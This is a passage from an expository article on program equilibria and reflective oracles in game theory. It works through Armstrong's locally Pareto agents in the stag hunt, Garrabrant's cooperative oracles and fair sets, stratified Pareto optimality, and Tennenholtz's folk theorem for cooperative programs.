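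However, the guarantee wouldn't help two yellow agents. In the running game, the outcome where only one player cooperates is Pareto optimal and gives that player 0, so the guaranteed payoff is also 0, which is less than each gets from mutual defection. The paper also shows that its bound can't be raised in general, because players with certain beliefs may fail to agree on anything better.

### When every small change makes things worse

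LP considers only small changes, and in the running game this is enough because both players can always gain by cooperating a little more. Armstrong uses the stag hunt to show that it isn't always enough. Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Two stag hunters get 4 each, but a lone stag hunter gets 0. (Armstrong's text gives the 3 and the 0, and his thresholds imply the 4.)

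If the hunters choose stag with probabilities p and q, the first expects

4pq + 3(1 − p).

When the hunters' probabilities of hunting stag, p and q, both rise by a small amount t, each hunter's payoff changes by about (4p + 4q − 3)t. At mutual hare hunting, p and q are both 0, so each hunter would lose about 3t. LP finds no small improvement and stays there, although both hunters would get 4 instead of 3 if they switched to stag together.

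Hunting more stag helps both hunters only when their probabilities of hunting stag, p and q, add up to more than 3/4. If the probabilities are equal, each must be above 3/8. If one hunter always hunts hare, the other must hunt stag with probability above 3/4. Letting the two probabilities rise at different rates doesn't change these thresholds.

LP can also get stuck at outcomes worse than mutual hare. If p + q = 3/4, neither raising nor lowering the probabilities gives LP a clear joint improvement, so the oracle can predict any pair on this line. The first hunter gets 3 − 4p² and the second gets 3 − 4q². If both hunt stag with probability 3/8, each gets about 2.44, less than they would get by always hunting hare. neLP avoids these outcomes because its security level in the stag hunt is 3, but it can still get stuck at mutual hare.

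Armstrong's remedy is an agent called P, which raises its probability of hunting stag until local improvements become possible. If two copies of P each go slightly above 3/8, the joint-improvement step then moves them to mutual stag. To get an ordinary LP to hunt stag too, P must be programmed to go as high as 3/4 by itself.

This lowers P's payoff against a player that always hunts hare. P expects 3 × 5/8 = 1.875 if it hunts stag with probability 3/8, but only 3/4 if it does so with probability 3/4. Always hunting hare would have given it 3. Armstrong gives the payoff of 3/4, which assumes that P stops at a probability of 3/4. But P has to go slightly higher to be sure of moving LP, and its joint-improvement step then applies. Because both players would gain if both hunted stag more often, that step keeps raising P's probability, even though the other player never changes, until P always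 hunts stag and gets 0.

Adding neLP's security clause would prevent these losses, but it would also keep P in the trap. When both hunters choose stag with the same probability s, each expects 3 − 3s + 4s², which is below 3 until s passes 3/4. An agent that refuses to accept less than 3 would go back to hunting hare long before that. Reaching mutual stag by small steps therefore requires an agent to accept less than the 3 it could have guaranteed by hunting hare.

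### Outcomes that need a shared signal

In the running game, players who randomise separately can produce every pair of average payoffs that a shared coin could. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 2, whatever the opponent does, so the average payoffs depend only on each player's probability of cooperating. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls payoffs additively separable when they are sums of a part from each player's action, as they are here.

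The running game is unusual in this respect, as Armstrong shows with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has a larger reward for defecting alone. Suppose a lone defector gets 6 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stay the same. With a shared coin, the players could take turns being the lone defector, for an average of 3 each. If they randomise separately and both cooperate with probability s, each expects

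1 + 4s − 3s².

This peaks at 7/3, or about 2.33, when s = 2/3. Without a shared signal, the players can't reliably avoid both cooperating or both defecting. LP still finds an outcome with no small joint improvement, but only among the outcomes the players can produce by randomising separately.

The gap is larger in games where players mainly need to coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, players could use a shared coin flip to choose the same place and average 1.5 each. Without it, the best equal payoff is 3/4. LP can get stuck there, although both players would do better by going to either place together.

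Armstrong's last agent, GP ("globally Pareto"), uses a random signal that both players see before they act. It predicts how the two players' actions depend on the signal and compares the result with every outcome that a shared signal makes possible. If another outcome would be better for both, GP changes its behaviour for a small fraction ε of the signal's values, moving toward a Pareto optimal outcome. As with LP, the change is meant to make the prediction false.

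In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the larger reward, GP can aim for a payoff of 3 for each player. For half of the values it changes, it cooperates and relies on the other player to defect, and for the other half it defects and relies on the other player to cooperate. In the stag hunt, GP recognises that both players hunting stag is better than both hunting hare without passing through the worse outcomes in between, so two GPs can't get stuck hunting hare.

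But in Armstrong's sketch, GP chooses at random which signal values to change, and if the two players choose separately, the signal doesn't coordinate them. Suppose the oracle predicts that both players ignore the signal and cooperate half the time, for an average payoff of 2.25 each. Each GP then aims for the outcome worth 3 and makes its changes, half towards cooperating and half towards defecting. It still cooperates half the time for every signal value, so the prediction stays true.

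The players can avoid this if their programs agree in advance on what each signal value means. For example, the first might cooperate and the second defect when the signal is below one half, and they would swap roles otherwise. Any prediction that departs from this pattern is then false, and two GPs get 3 each. The agreement also settles how they divide the gains, so players with different demands would still have to agree on a division.

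GP has the same weakness as LP against opponents that never change. Against a constant hare hunter, every available outcome is worse for both players than mutual stag, so GP keeps moving towards stag until it always hunts stag and gets 0. It then can't move any further, and the prediction is stable even though it isn't Pareto optimal. Armstrong mentions non-exploitable versions of GP, which would need a security clause like neLP's.

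Shared signals also matter for programs that simulate each other instead of using an oracle. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. They can take 10 each, but if one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can stop a defector if they both hire lawyers, which gives everyone 9, but one lawyer alone achieves nothing.

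Suppose the programs randomise separately and one pirate secretly defects three times in four. The other two can detect this in their simulations, but not always in the same game, so sometimes only one of them hires a lawyer. The defector can expect at least 10.65, whatever response the others have chosen. With a shared random sequence, the programs can respond together, and a payoff of 10 each becomes an equilibrium. In games with additively separable payoffs, they don't need the shared sequence, because one player's response is just as effective whether or not it coincides with another's.

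### Is this superrationality?

For exact copies, LP comes close to Hofstadter's rule. Copies that make the same queries share a single probability s, so changing s changes how both behave. In the running game, this rules out the unequal outcomes in the table and leaves only full cooperation. In Chicken, each copy's expected payoff is 5s − 3s², and LP has a joint improvement available unless s = 5/6, the superrational answer.

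In the stag hunt, Hofstadter's rule compares every shared probability and picks s = 1, for a payoff of 4. LP compares each probability only with its neighbours, so two copies can stop at 0 or 3/8 as well as at 1. When LP plays an exact copy, it is in effect a local version of the superrational rule. Armstrong's argument extends it to players with different code by dropping the guarantee that they will act alike.

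The two approaches also justify cooperation differently. Hofstadter's argument depends on each player expecting similar reasoners to choose alike. LP doesn't need that expectation because it is programmed to pursue joint gains. In the running game, LP raises p even though this lowers its own payoff, because of what the opponent would gain and might do in return.

LP also needs to know its opponent's payoffs to recognise a joint improvement, whereas a best-response agent needs only its own. The green and yellow agents also need a way to compare the two players' gains. Doubling all the opponent's payoffs wouldn't change its choices as a payoff maximiser, but a rule that requires a quarter of the opponent's gain would then require twice as much. The oracle can't determine what counts as a fair share, so whoever writes the agent has to decide.

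## Can the choice of oracle select cooperation?

NicerBot and Armstrong's agents work by making predictions of bad outcomes false. *Cooperative Oracles* instead leaves each program's response rule alone and chooses among the oracles whose predictions are true. In this series of forum posts from June 2017, Scott Garrabrant presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle chosen from all the consistent ones so that the players in a game get an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those their programs allow.

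When two plain matching programs play each other in the running game, any shared probability of cooperating is consistent. Only full cooperation is Pareto optimal, so with a cooperative oracle both programs cooperate fully. The programs still follow their code and the oracle still answers truthfully, because choosing a cooperative oracle only selects among the probabilities that the definition of a reflective oracle allows.

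A cooperative oracle never predicts mutual defection between matching programs, so it gets around the earlier argument that an agent responding only to its opponent's probability can't both avoid every loss and be sure of cooperating with a copy. But a matching program then depends on having the right oracle, which no player can arrange alone.

### What selection can't change

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for best-response agents, the consistent outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. A cooperative oracle can therefore only pick the better equilibria. This helps in Armstrong's stag hunt, which has three equilibria. The one where both hunters choose stag pays 4 each, while the one where both choose hare and the one where each chooses stag with probability 3/4 pay only 3 each. A cooperative oracle therefore selects mutual stag, so two selfish players avoid the worse outcome in which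 Armstrong's LP can get stuck.

In Chicken, the oracle excludes the mixed equilibrium, which gives each driver 2, because when one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second still gets 2. Either driver could be the one who goes straight. The running game, however, has only one equilibrium to select, so best-response agents still defect.

Choosing the oracle also can't help if the players' response rules allow only a bad outcome. Suppose one player cooperates with the same probability as its opponent, and the other with a slightly lower probability than its opponent, or 0 if that would be negative. Then the only consistent outcome is mutual defection, however small the difference.

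### Which outcomes does a player accept?

Garrabrant describes what each player will agree to with a fair set, which formalises the same idea as Armstrong's allowable regions. A player's fair set contains the outcomes in which that player doesn't consider itself exploited, and may include outcomes in which it exploits others.

Player i takes its actions with probabilities rᵢ, and r lists these probabilities for every player. A set of outcomes Fᵢ can serve as player i's fair set only if some rule fᵢ assigns to each r a set of acceptable probabilities for player i, and Fᵢ contains exactly those r for which rᵢ belongs to fᵢ(r). Each set fᵢ(r) must be nonempty and convex, and the graph of fᵢ must be closed, as Kakutani's theorem requires.

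Because the sets must be nonempty, a player must have some acceptable response to anything the others do. A player in the running game can't simply demand a payoff of at least 1.5, because it can't get more than 1 against a constant defector. It can make the demand if it also accepts defecting whenever 1.5 is out of reach, but then the fair set includes mutual defection.

*Cooperative Oracles*, in its part on bargaining, proves that the fair sets always have outcomes in common and that at least one of these is Pareto optimal among them. The proof has four steps:

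1. Combine the players' rules into one rule, f(r) = f₁(r) × … × fₙ(r), which returns every combination of acceptable responses. This rule also meets Kakutani's conditions, so it has a fixed point.
2. At a fixed point, each rᵢ belongs to fᵢ(r), so r lies in every player's fair set. Let F be the set of all such outcomes. It is compact because the combined rule has a closed graph.
3. The payoffs are continuous, so the first player's payoff has a maximum on F. Keep only the outcomes that reach it, then keep those among them that are best for the second player, and so on through all the players.
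4. Any outcome that remains is Pareto optimal in F. An alternative that hurt nobody would have to match the first player's maximum, then the second's, and so on, so it couldn't help anybody either.

Step 3 favours the first player, but its only purpose is to show that an optimum exists, and maximising the sum of the payoffs would show this too. If F has several Pareto optimal outcomes, the bargaining procedure picks one arbitrarily.

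### Equal treatment and a demand for more

Suppose both players in the running game consider themselves exploited if the other gets more. The first player then accepts an outcome when

1 − q + 2p ≤ 1 − p + 2q,

which simplifies to p ≤ q. This is a valid fair set because the player can respond with the smaller of p and q, where p is the oracle's prediction about the player itself. The response equals p exactly when p ≤ q. The second player accepts q ≤ p, so both accept only outcomes with p = q. The best of these is full cooperation, for 2 each.

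In Garrabrant's second example, the players have incompatible ideas of fairness. The example builds on an informal principle from Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which is that a player should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. Yudkowsky imagines a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which constant cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. A player who considers 12 each fair should refuse a split of 9 for itself and 14 for the opponent. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent, because the opponent then gets less than 12.

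In the running game, suppose that each player thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give the player 2.1 and its opponent 1.8. (Garrabrant's own payoffs are all one point lower, which changes nothing in the calculation.) If the player gets less than 2.1, it lowers the most it will let the opponent have by a tenth of the shortfall. Writing u₁ and u₂ for the two payoffs, the first player accepts an outcome when

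u₂ ≤ 1.8 − 0.1(2.1 − u₁).

Substituting the payoff formulas gives 2.1p ≤ 0.69 + 1.2q, or

p ≤ (23 + 40q)/70.

The second player's condition is the same with p and q exchanged. Together, the two conditions allow a kite-shaped region with one corner at mutual defection and the opposite corner where both conditions hold with equality. At that opposite corner p = q, so 70p = 23 + 40p and p = 23/30. Each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets 53/30, or about 1.77. Moving along either boundary towards this corner raises both payoffs, so no other outcome in the region is Pareto optimal.

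Each player therefore gets slightly less than the 1.8 the other was willing to allow. Without the deduction of a tenth, the corner would be at p = q = 0.8 and both would get exactly 1.8. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed that version, in which each player gets what the other considers fair for it. Another commenter objected that it gives players no reason to be generous, because a player can treat its opponent as badly as it likes without changing its own payoff. In this example, the deduction lowers each player's payoff by about 0.03 and gives both a reason to agree.

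The table shows the row player's payoff in the running game with a cooperative oracle. The equal-treatment player accepts an outcome if the other player doesn't get more than it does, and the demanding player uses the 90% rule. A range means the oracle could select any payoff within it.

| Player | Against equal treatment | Against demanding | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
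|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 2 | 1.77 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Demanding | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.1 to 3 | 0.67 to 1 |

The last entry in the table shows a gap in the second example. Against a constant defector, the demanding player's condition becomes p ≤ 23/70, so it is willing to cooperate nearly a third of the time for nothing in return. The second part of Yudkowsky's principle, that a player should fall below its Nash payoff only if its opponent does too, rules this out. The demanding player could satisfy this part by also requiring p ≤ 2q, which keeps its payoff at 1 or more and leaves the 23/30 bargain unchanged.

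### When the players' demands don't settle the outcome

The constant cooperator is Garrabrant's third example. It accepts any outcome in which it cooperates, so q = 1. The equal-treatment player then accepts any p ≤ 1, so every value of p is consistent. The equal-treatment player gets 3 − p and the constant cooperator gets 2p, so any change in p helps one and hurts the other. All these outcomes are Pareto optimal, from 3 and 0 at p = 0 to 2 each at p = 1, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

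A plain matching program avoids this uncertainty. Its fair set contains only p = q, not everything with p ≤ q, so it must cooperate with a constant cooperator. Both fair sets give the same result when a program plays a copy of itself, but they leave the oracle different amounts of freedom against other opponents.

One commenter suggested applying the players' ideas of fairness again to the Pareto optimal outcomes, and repeating this until nothing changed. Garrabrant replied that this would break the method. In the original game, players can reject an outcome by changing their own actions. Once only the Pareto optimal outcomes remain, their choices are no longer independent, and they may not be able to do this.

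Fair sets reduce a group problem to an individual one, because each player only has to state what it will accept, and the oracle finds a division that suits everyone. But the introduction to *Cooperative Oracles* describes the question of what a player should consider fair as wide open.

### The jailer problem

The discussion so far has considered only one game, but a reflective oracle answers questions about every program. Garrabrant's group imagines each program as having a payoff function, perhaps written as a comment in its code. For any such program, there is another with exactly the opposite payoffs. Any change of oracle that helps one hurts the other, so every reflective oracle is Pareto optimal, and requiring Pareto optimality doesn't narrow the choice.

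A single onlooker is enough to cause the problem. Suppose two equal-treatment players are prisoners, and a jailer, who takes no actions, gets minus the sum of their payoffs. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each prisoner's payoff from 1 to 2 but lowers the jailer's from −2 to −4. Every outcome with p = q is now Pareto optimal for all three.

Intuitively, the jailer's preferences shouldn't count because the jailer is only watching. To express this, Garrabrant records which players each player depends on. In a finite game, a player's payoff and fair set may refer only to the actions of those players. If A depends on B and B depends on C, then A also depends on C. The prisoners depend on each other and the jailer depends on both of them, but neither prisoner depends on the jailer.

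A change of outcome is a stratified Pareto improvement for a particular player if it meets three conditions:

- That player's payoff rises.
- No player that it depends on gets less.
- Every player that doesn't depend on it acts as before.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has an improvement of this kind within the outcomes that everyone's fair sets allow.

Consider the outcome where both prisoners cooperate half the time. Moving to full cooperation is a stratified improvement for either prisoner. It makes the jailer worse off, but the second condition allows this because the prisoners don't depend on the jailer. The third condition also allows it, because the jailer does depend on the prisoners. The jailer has no stratified improvement of its own. Any gain for the jailer would require the prisoners to act differently, which the third condition forbids because they don't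 depend on the jailer. Full cooperation is therefore the only stratified Pareto optimum.

Such an optimum exists in every finite game of this kind. To find one, we start with a group of players who all depend on one another and on nobody else, and choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal for them. We then fix their actions, remove them from the game and repeat with the remaining players. In this example, the first step fixes the prisoners' actions, which leaves the jailer nothing to choose.

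### What if the onlooker has a tiny influence?

A commenter on Garrabrant's proposal found a small change that undoes this result. Suppose the jailer must choose one of the prisoners to receive a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰. Each prisoner's payoff now depends on the jailer's action, so all three belong to the same group. The payoffs still add up to zero, so every outcome with p = q is again optimal. It seems clear that the prisoners should still ignore the jailer, but the definition has no degrees of dependence. The reply accepted the objection and called better notions of dependence the most interesting direction for further work.

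The version for programs has a similar weakness, because it counts one program as depending on another if the first may query the oracle about the second. A prisoner's program that queried the oracle about the jailer and then ignored the answer would count as depending on the jailer. The introduction to the series calls this definition "clunky" and mentions alternatives based on what the programs compute.

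Another comment proposed a different test: an outcome passes if no group of players can raise all its members' payoffs whatever everyone else does. This is close to what game theorists call the core. It handles the jailer with the bonus well, since prisoners who both defect could switch to cooperation together and get at least 2 each, whoever received the bonus. But in some games no outcome passes. For example, if three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, some pair can always do better by cutting out the third person.

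### A chain with no beginning

The method of fixing one group at a time needs a group to start with. With infinitely many players there may not be one, as Garrabrant shows with a line of players numbered by all the integers, positive and negative. Each player outputs 1 with some probability, and that probability is also its payoff. If the previous player's probability is positive, the player must use half of it. If the previous player's probability is 0, the player may use any probability. Each player therefore depends on all the players before it.

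A positive probability doubles with each step back along the line, which can't continue forever because no probability can exceed 1. So either every player has probability 0, or there is a first player with a positive probability and each later player has half the probability of the one before.

Neither case is stratified Pareto optimal. Suppose player 5 is the first with a positive probability. Player 4 could then raise its own probability from 0 to 1. The players before it would be unaffected. Those after it might lose, but the criterion doesn't protect them because they depend on player 4. Player 3 can then do the same, then player 2, and so on without end.

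Garrabrant's remedy is to include limits. For each player separately, we take the set of outcomes in which that player has no stratified improvement and add every limit of outcomes in that set. An outcome is almost stratified Pareto optimal if it belongs to every player's enlarged set. In the chain, we can start the positive probabilities further and further back, so that each player's probability is halved more times and approaches 0. The outcome in which everyone has probability 0 is therefore almost stratified Pareto optimal.

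That is the worst outcome for every player in the chain, and it is the only one that passes the test. If some player were the first with a positive probability, the player just before it could still raise its own probability, and no sequence of outcomes optimal for that earlier player approaches such an outcome. Garrabrant defends the weaker test by arguing that players have only roughly continuous access to what others do, so an improvement should count against an outcome only if nearby outcomes can also be improved. The problem does not arise if the line has a first player, who can choose 1 and leave everyone else to follow.

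### From outcomes to oracles

In September 2018, Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, extended these results from outcomes of games to oracles. In this version, a player consists of two programs, one that chooses the player's action and one whose probability of outputting 1 is the player's payoff. An improvement is a switch from one reflective oracle to another. The third condition now requires that players who don't depend on the improving player keep the same payoffs.

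Diffractor's first theorem states that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players. The same oracle is fully stratified Pareto optimal for players whose chain of dependence ends after finitely many steps in finite groups. These include the players in any ordinary game where finitely many players make queries only about one another.

The second theorem connects this oracle to particular games. It states that every outcome consistent with the players' response rules results from some reflective oracle, provided that the game meets these conditions:

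- It has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions.
- The players query the oracle about one another and about nobody else.
- Their programs finish with probability 1.
- Each player's probabilities of acting change continuously with the predictions about everyone.

A corollary states that if a consistent outcome is Pareto optimal among the consistent ones, some cooperative oracle produces it. Diffractor sketched a proof of a weaker form of the first theorem but omitted the other proofs because they were long, and offered to post them if readers were interested. The second theorem and its corollary therefore have no public proof.

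The corollary also means that there can be more than one cooperative oracle, so the phrase "the cooperative oracle" is misleading. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose each player goes wherever the other is more likely to go, switching rapidly but continuously as the probability crosses one half. Both may go to boxing, both may go to the ballet, or each may choose at random and have an expected payoff of only 3/4. A cooperative oracle rules out the last case, and because both players consult the same oracle, they go to the same place. But some cooperative oracles lead them to boxing and others to the ballet, so the player who prefers the ballet may always end up at boxing.

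Diffractor describes a rule for Chicken that reaches the superrational outcome. A driver using the rule swerves with the same probability as the opponent, unless the opponent swerves more than 5/6 of the time, in which case the driver goes straight. When both drivers use the rule, every shared probability of swerving up to 5/6 is consistent, and a cooperative oracle selects 5/6, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 25/12. When the opponent plays a best response instead, there are only two consistent outcomes. One is the mixed equilibrium, which gives each driver 2. The oracle selects the other, in which the driver using the rule goes straight and gets 3, while the opponent swerves and gets 2.

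However, the number 5/6 came from whoever wrote the rule, not from the oracle, just as whoever writes a matching program sets its ceiling at full cooperation. Diffractor names the lack of a general rule as an open problem. Best-response agents can follow the instruction to maximise their payoff in every game, but no known instruction of similar generality resists exploitation and leads opponents towards Pareto optimal outcomes.

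A better rule would exploit constant cooperators and some other opponents too. Suppose the opponent's probability of cooperating is 0.1 higher than the player's, capped at 1. The player does best at p = 0.9, where the opponent already always cooperates, and gets 2.1. Under the matching rule, the player would cooperate with certainty and get 2.

### Is the third condition necessary?

A commenter on Diffractor's work objected that the stratified definition does the opposite of what it should. The test needs to count more changes as improvements, so that fewer outcomes are optimal. The commenter argued that every stratified improvement is already an ordinary Pareto improvement, because the second condition requires that certain players don't lose and the third requires that the rest stay the same. They suggested dropping the third condition.

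Diffractor replied that the two conditions together still admit changes that the ordinary test rejects, and the jailer example supports this. The second condition covers the players that the improving player depends on, and the third covers those that don't depend on it. Neither covers a player like the jailer, who depends on the prisoners while they don't depend on the jailer, so the jailer may lose. (The confusion is understandable, because Diffractor's formula for dependence runs in the opposite direction from the explanation in words.)

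Diffractor includes the third condition because all players share one oracle, and improving it for a stag hunt shouldn't harm players in an unrelated game of Chicken. A stronger reason, which neither side gave, is that without the condition there may be no oracle that is optimal for every player. Suppose a program has the same payoff whatever it does, and the oracle can make it output 1 with any probability. One onlooker wants that probability to be high and another wants it to be low. Without the third condition, some change to the probability is always an improvement for one of them, so no oracle is optimal for both. The condition rules out improving one onlooker's payoff at the other's expense, so every probability is optimal.

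The same commenter also questioned the "almost" version, arguing that adding limits to an empty set leaves it empty, so if no oracle is optimal, none should be almost optimal. Diffractor answered that the limits are added to each player's set of optimal oracles before the sets are intersected. Each player's set is nonempty, and the sets may have a point in common only after the limits have been added.

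### Why must responses be continuous?

Diffractor had already found in January 2018 that continuity was the hardest condition to avoid, and the least realistic. In Matching Pennies, the player who wants to match should choose heads if the opponent is more likely to choose heads, and tails if tails is more likely. At exactly one half, any mixture is equally good. A continuous player can't jump from tails to heads as the opponent's probability of heads crosses one half, so it has to move through the mixtures in between, however quickly.

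The fair-set proof handles jumps by allowing a whole convex set of responses at the point where the jump occurs. Such a set is harder to interpret for an actual program, which has only one piece of code. One interpretation is that the program may never finish, so the oracle can assign its missing output freely. Diffractor rejects this as unrealistic, because a player facing a coin toss does eventually make a move.

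The other interpretation is that the set contains all the responses that different oracles would produce, since an oracle may answer at random when the threshold in a query equals the true probability. This set need not be convex. For example, one player tosses a fair coin, and a second player with three moves asks the oracle whether the coin comes up 1 with probability greater than 1/2. If the answer is no, the second player plays move 3. If it is yes, the player asks again, then plays move 1 after another yes and move 2 after a no.

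The oracle may say yes with any probability x, and its answers are independent. The second player therefore makes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle with x = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Oracle with x = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the two | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Oracle with x ≈ 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

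A convex set containing the first two rows would also contain their average. But x must be about 0.79 to give move 1 the average's probability of 62.5%, and the other two probabilities then don't match the average. No oracle produces the average, so a bargain that relied on it would be acceptable in theory, but these programs could not play it.

The problem doesn't affect the main examples. The matching rule is continuous, so it meets the theorem's condition. The two-action agent of Fallenstein and colleagues isn't continuous, but their proof already matches each equilibrium to an oracle. Diffractor's rule for Chicken jumps at 5/6, so the second theorem doesn't cover it as stated, but replacing the jump with a steep slope would give the same result.

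### Can players find such an outcome themselves?

A cooperative oracle is an idealised object, and knowing that one exists isn't enough for players to reach the outcome it would select. *Distributed Cooperation*, a forum post describing an idea from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a procedure for finite games. The procedure divides the possible outcomes into small cells, and the players eliminate cells until one is left.

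A player rules out a cell if its response rule would reject every outcome in that cell, whatever the others did. Each player ranks the cells by its own payoff at the centre of the cell. If two cells give it the same payoff but one is better for the others, it ranks that one higher. The players then go through rounds:

1. A random process divides the cells already ruled out among the players, each of whom becomes responsible for some of them.
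2. Each player may change its response rule, as long as the new rule meets Kakutani's conditions and rules out every cell that the player is responsible for.
3. The new rule may also rule out further cells, but the player must start with the one it likes least and work upwards.

A very coarse version of the running game shows why the players exchange responsibilities. A player's probability of cooperating is low if it is at most 1/2 and high if it is at least 1/2. This gives four cells, with these payoffs at their centres.

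| | Second player low | Second player high |
|---|---|---|
| First player low | 1.25, 1.25 | 2.25, 0.75 |
| First player high | 0.75, 2.25 | 1.75, 1.75 |

In the first round, each player rules out the cell where it alone cooperates at a high rate. The first player does this by responding to low with low, and the second does the same. Both would next like to rule out the low–low cell, but neither can while it must also keep ruling out its original cell. If the first player ruled out both cells in which the second is low, it would have no acceptable response to a low opponent, and Kakutani's conditions require one.

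If the random process now swaps their responsibilities, the first player has to rule out the cell where only the second is high, which it can do by always responding with high. That also rules out low–low, leaving high–high. Taking over the other player's cell doesn't hurt the first player at this point, because the second had already made that cell impossible. But the first player now cooperates at a high rate whatever happens, which is safe only if the second keeps to the procedure.

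*Distributed Cooperation* proves that the process can always continue while at least two cells remain. Two different cells must differ in at least one player's probabilities, so some player's least-liked remaining cell differs from another remaining cell in that player's own probabilities. The player can reject its least-liked cell by moving towards its own probabilities in the other cell, the backup. Some assignment of responsibilities lets the other players cover the cells already eliminated, and if the random process keeps making new assignments, it eventually reaches one that works.

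The final cell is Pareto optimal among the cells. If another cell were better for some player and worse for none, every player would rank it higher, so no player could have eliminated it while the final cell remained.

A comment on the post points out that this doesn't make the result nearly Pareto optimal in the original game, because the payoffs at the centres are only approximate. Suppose three players finish in a cell with payoffs of 2, 2 and 3, after rejecting one whose centre has payoffs of 100, 100 and 2.9999999. The third player slightly prefers the first cell. Yet the rejected cell might contain an outcome with payoffs of 100, 100 and 3, which is much better for two players and no worse for the third. Smaller cells reduce the error in each payoff but may not remove the problem.

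The respondent accepted this and proposed a weaker guarantee, that no other outcome is better for every player by more than a small amount δ. The example above satisfies it because the third player gains nothing. This version would also make the tie-breaking rule unnecessary. Both participants wanted to remove that rule because selfish players have no obvious reason to follow it. The respondent promised to work on a proof.

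### Did a formal theory follow?

Garrabrant stopped writing the series because a coauthor was trying to turn it into a formal paper. He had planned a part on other notions of dependence, the issue that the jailer's tiny bonus exposes. Anthony DiGiovanni, who later worked on safe Pareto improvements, asked in a comment on the introduction to *Cooperative Oracles* whether anyone had written the paper. Garrabrant replied that he didn't intend to return to the subject and referred him to Diffractor's 2018 work. No formal paper on cooperative oracles seems to have appeared since.

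Later research on reflective oracles has had other aims. Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to select a fixed point of the players' beliefs about one another, so that even players who don't know what game they are in can learn to play approximate Nash equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues define a related oracle for their self-predicting agents and prove that at least one exists for each suitable starting belief. Proving existence doesn't determine which oracle to use if there are several.

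## Would self-interested players choose these programs?

A matching program can cooperate, and NicerBot can ensure that two copies do, but players still have to choose these programs. A player who cares only about their own payoff could instead submit a program that always defects. Whether they would depends on how the other player's program responds.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example of such a choice. Two charitable funds each have a final $10,000 to donate. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it. The first fund also values a dollar spent cleaning Town 1's streets at 3 units, and the second also values a dollar spent cleaning Town 2's streets at 3 units. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean their own towns, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets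 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. Dividing these payoffs by 10,000 and subtracting 2 from each gives the running game.

In the game of actions, the funds choose where to send the money, and both clean their own streets. Suppose instead that each fund submits a program that can read the other's code and then makes the donation. A move in this larger game is a choice of program, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game.

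### From choosing actions to choosing programs

The term "program equilibrium" comes from Tennenholtz's 2004 paper of that name, which builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Howard had described the same program in 1988.

If both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, although it isn't an equilibrium of the game of actions. The opponent's action stays fixed when a player considers a switch in the game of actions, but in the program game only the opponent's program stays fixed, and its action may change.

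This works only if the programs learn something about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) studies programs that receive partial information about their opponents. If a program receives the same information whatever the opponent submits, its author is in effect choosing an action, and the players are playing the original game. But programs don't need full access to each other's code. NicerBot needs only the opponent's probability of cooperating, which a reflective oracle can supply.

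### Which outcomes can players sustain?

Tennenholtz proved what game theorists call a folk theorem, a description of all the payoffs that equilibria can produce. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states it, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The players can produce the payoffs by randomising separately.
- Each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold them.

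In the running game, the minimax payoff equals the security level, 1. Both players get at least 1 when neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other. This condition allows mutual defection, full cooperation and many unequal bargains. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who cooperates 60% of the time and another who always cooperates. With the running game's payoffs, the first gets 2.4 and the second gets 1.2.

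To sustain this bargain, both players can submit the same file. If the opponent's file is identical, the program has player 1 cooperate with probability 0.6 and player 2 cooperate with certainty. Otherwise, it defects. Player 2 might prefer an equal bargain, but switching to another program would lower their payoff from 1.2 to at most 1. The theorem rules out only outcomes where a player gets less than 1, such as one player always cooperating while the other always defects.

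*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes Tennenholtz's programs as "loop-free", so they always finish. The paper allows more general programs and reduces a player's payoff according to how long their program runs. It also credits Kalai and colleagues with a folk theorem for players whose actions can be correlated.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that players will choose it. Two programs that always defect also form an equilibrium, since no program can get more than 1 against a constant defector. Tennenholtz's program is as fragile as Howard's. Programs that respond to behaviour avoid this weakness, but we have to check separately whether an opponent can exploit them.

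### The best reply to NicerBot

NicerBot cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q against an opponent who cooperates with probability q. The opponent's program may be very elaborate, but NicerBot's response depends only on q. The opponent therefore gets

1 − q + 2p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

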